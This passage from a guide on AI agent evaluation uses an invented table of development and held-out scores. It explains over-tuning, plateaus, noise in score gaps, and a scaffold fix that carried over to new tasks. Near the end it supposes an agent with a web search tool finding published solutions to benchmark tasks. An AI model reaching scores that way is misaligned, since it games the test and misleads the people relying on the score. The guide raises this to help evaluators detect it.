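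The team itself could do better if it kept every version's result on every task. It could then run the same calculation on its own log, treating each version as a leaderboard entry. This would correct for luck in choosing among versions, but not for fixes written after someone read the transcripts, because those fixes raise the score on every sample of the same tasks.

### Development and held-out scores on one chart

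The most informative use of a log is to plot development and held-out scores against the number of iterations. In this invented evaluation, the team has 400 development tasks and 400 held-out tasks. It saves the current version every few iterations. After freezing the last one, it runs all the saved versions on the held-out tasks in one batch, so that the results can't influence development.

| Iterations | Development score | Held-out score | Gap |
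|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 5 | 48% | 47% | 1 |
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | 54% | 51% | 3 |
| 30 | 58% | 51% | 7 |
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 45 | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| 50 | 70% | 61% | 9 |

The team reports 61%, the score of the frozen version. Version 45 scored 62%, but switching to it now would mean choosing a version by its held-out score. If held-out tasks are scarce, the team can run only the first and last versions on them, as in the check with 64 fresh items. This gives an estimate of the total gain but doesn't show when it happened.

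The held-out score plateaus between iterations 10 and 40, staying at 50% or 51%. The development score rises by 8 points over the same period, so the team could not have seen the plateau while it was working. The plateau means that the team's changes had stopped helping on new tasks. Whether the model had reached its limit depends on what those changes were. If they were 30 rewordings of one prompt, for example, new tools might still raise the score.

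From iteration 20 to 40, the development score rises by 6 points and the held-out score falls by 1, so the gap widens from 3 points to 10. This is the usual pattern of over-tuning, but small gaps can arise by chance. If the first version and a later one get different results on 30% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is a little under 4 points. The gap at iteration 20 could then easily be noise, while the gap at iteration 40 probably isn't. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and even a gap of 10 could be noise.

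Later revisions can produce a gap without doing harm. Here the held-out score barely moved, so they were mostly useless on new tasks. If the held-out score had fallen by 8 points, the team would have reason to return to an earlier version and test that choice on fresh tasks.

Between iterations 40 and 45, both scores rise sharply, the held-out score by 12 points. Suppose the log shows that at iteration 43 the team found and fixed a fault in the scaffold that cut off long outputs from the agent's commands. The improvement carries over to new tasks because the fault affected those tasks too. If the team had stopped at iteration 40, it would have reported 50%, about 11 points less than it eventually got from the same model.

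If only the development score had jumped, the likely cause would be a fix that works only on the development tasks, such as hints copied from their solutions. A jump in both scores can also be misleading. If iteration 43 had added a web search tool, the agent might have found published solutions to tasks in both sets. Before accepting a late jump, someone should read transcripts of the newly solved tasks, including some held-out ones now that development is over.
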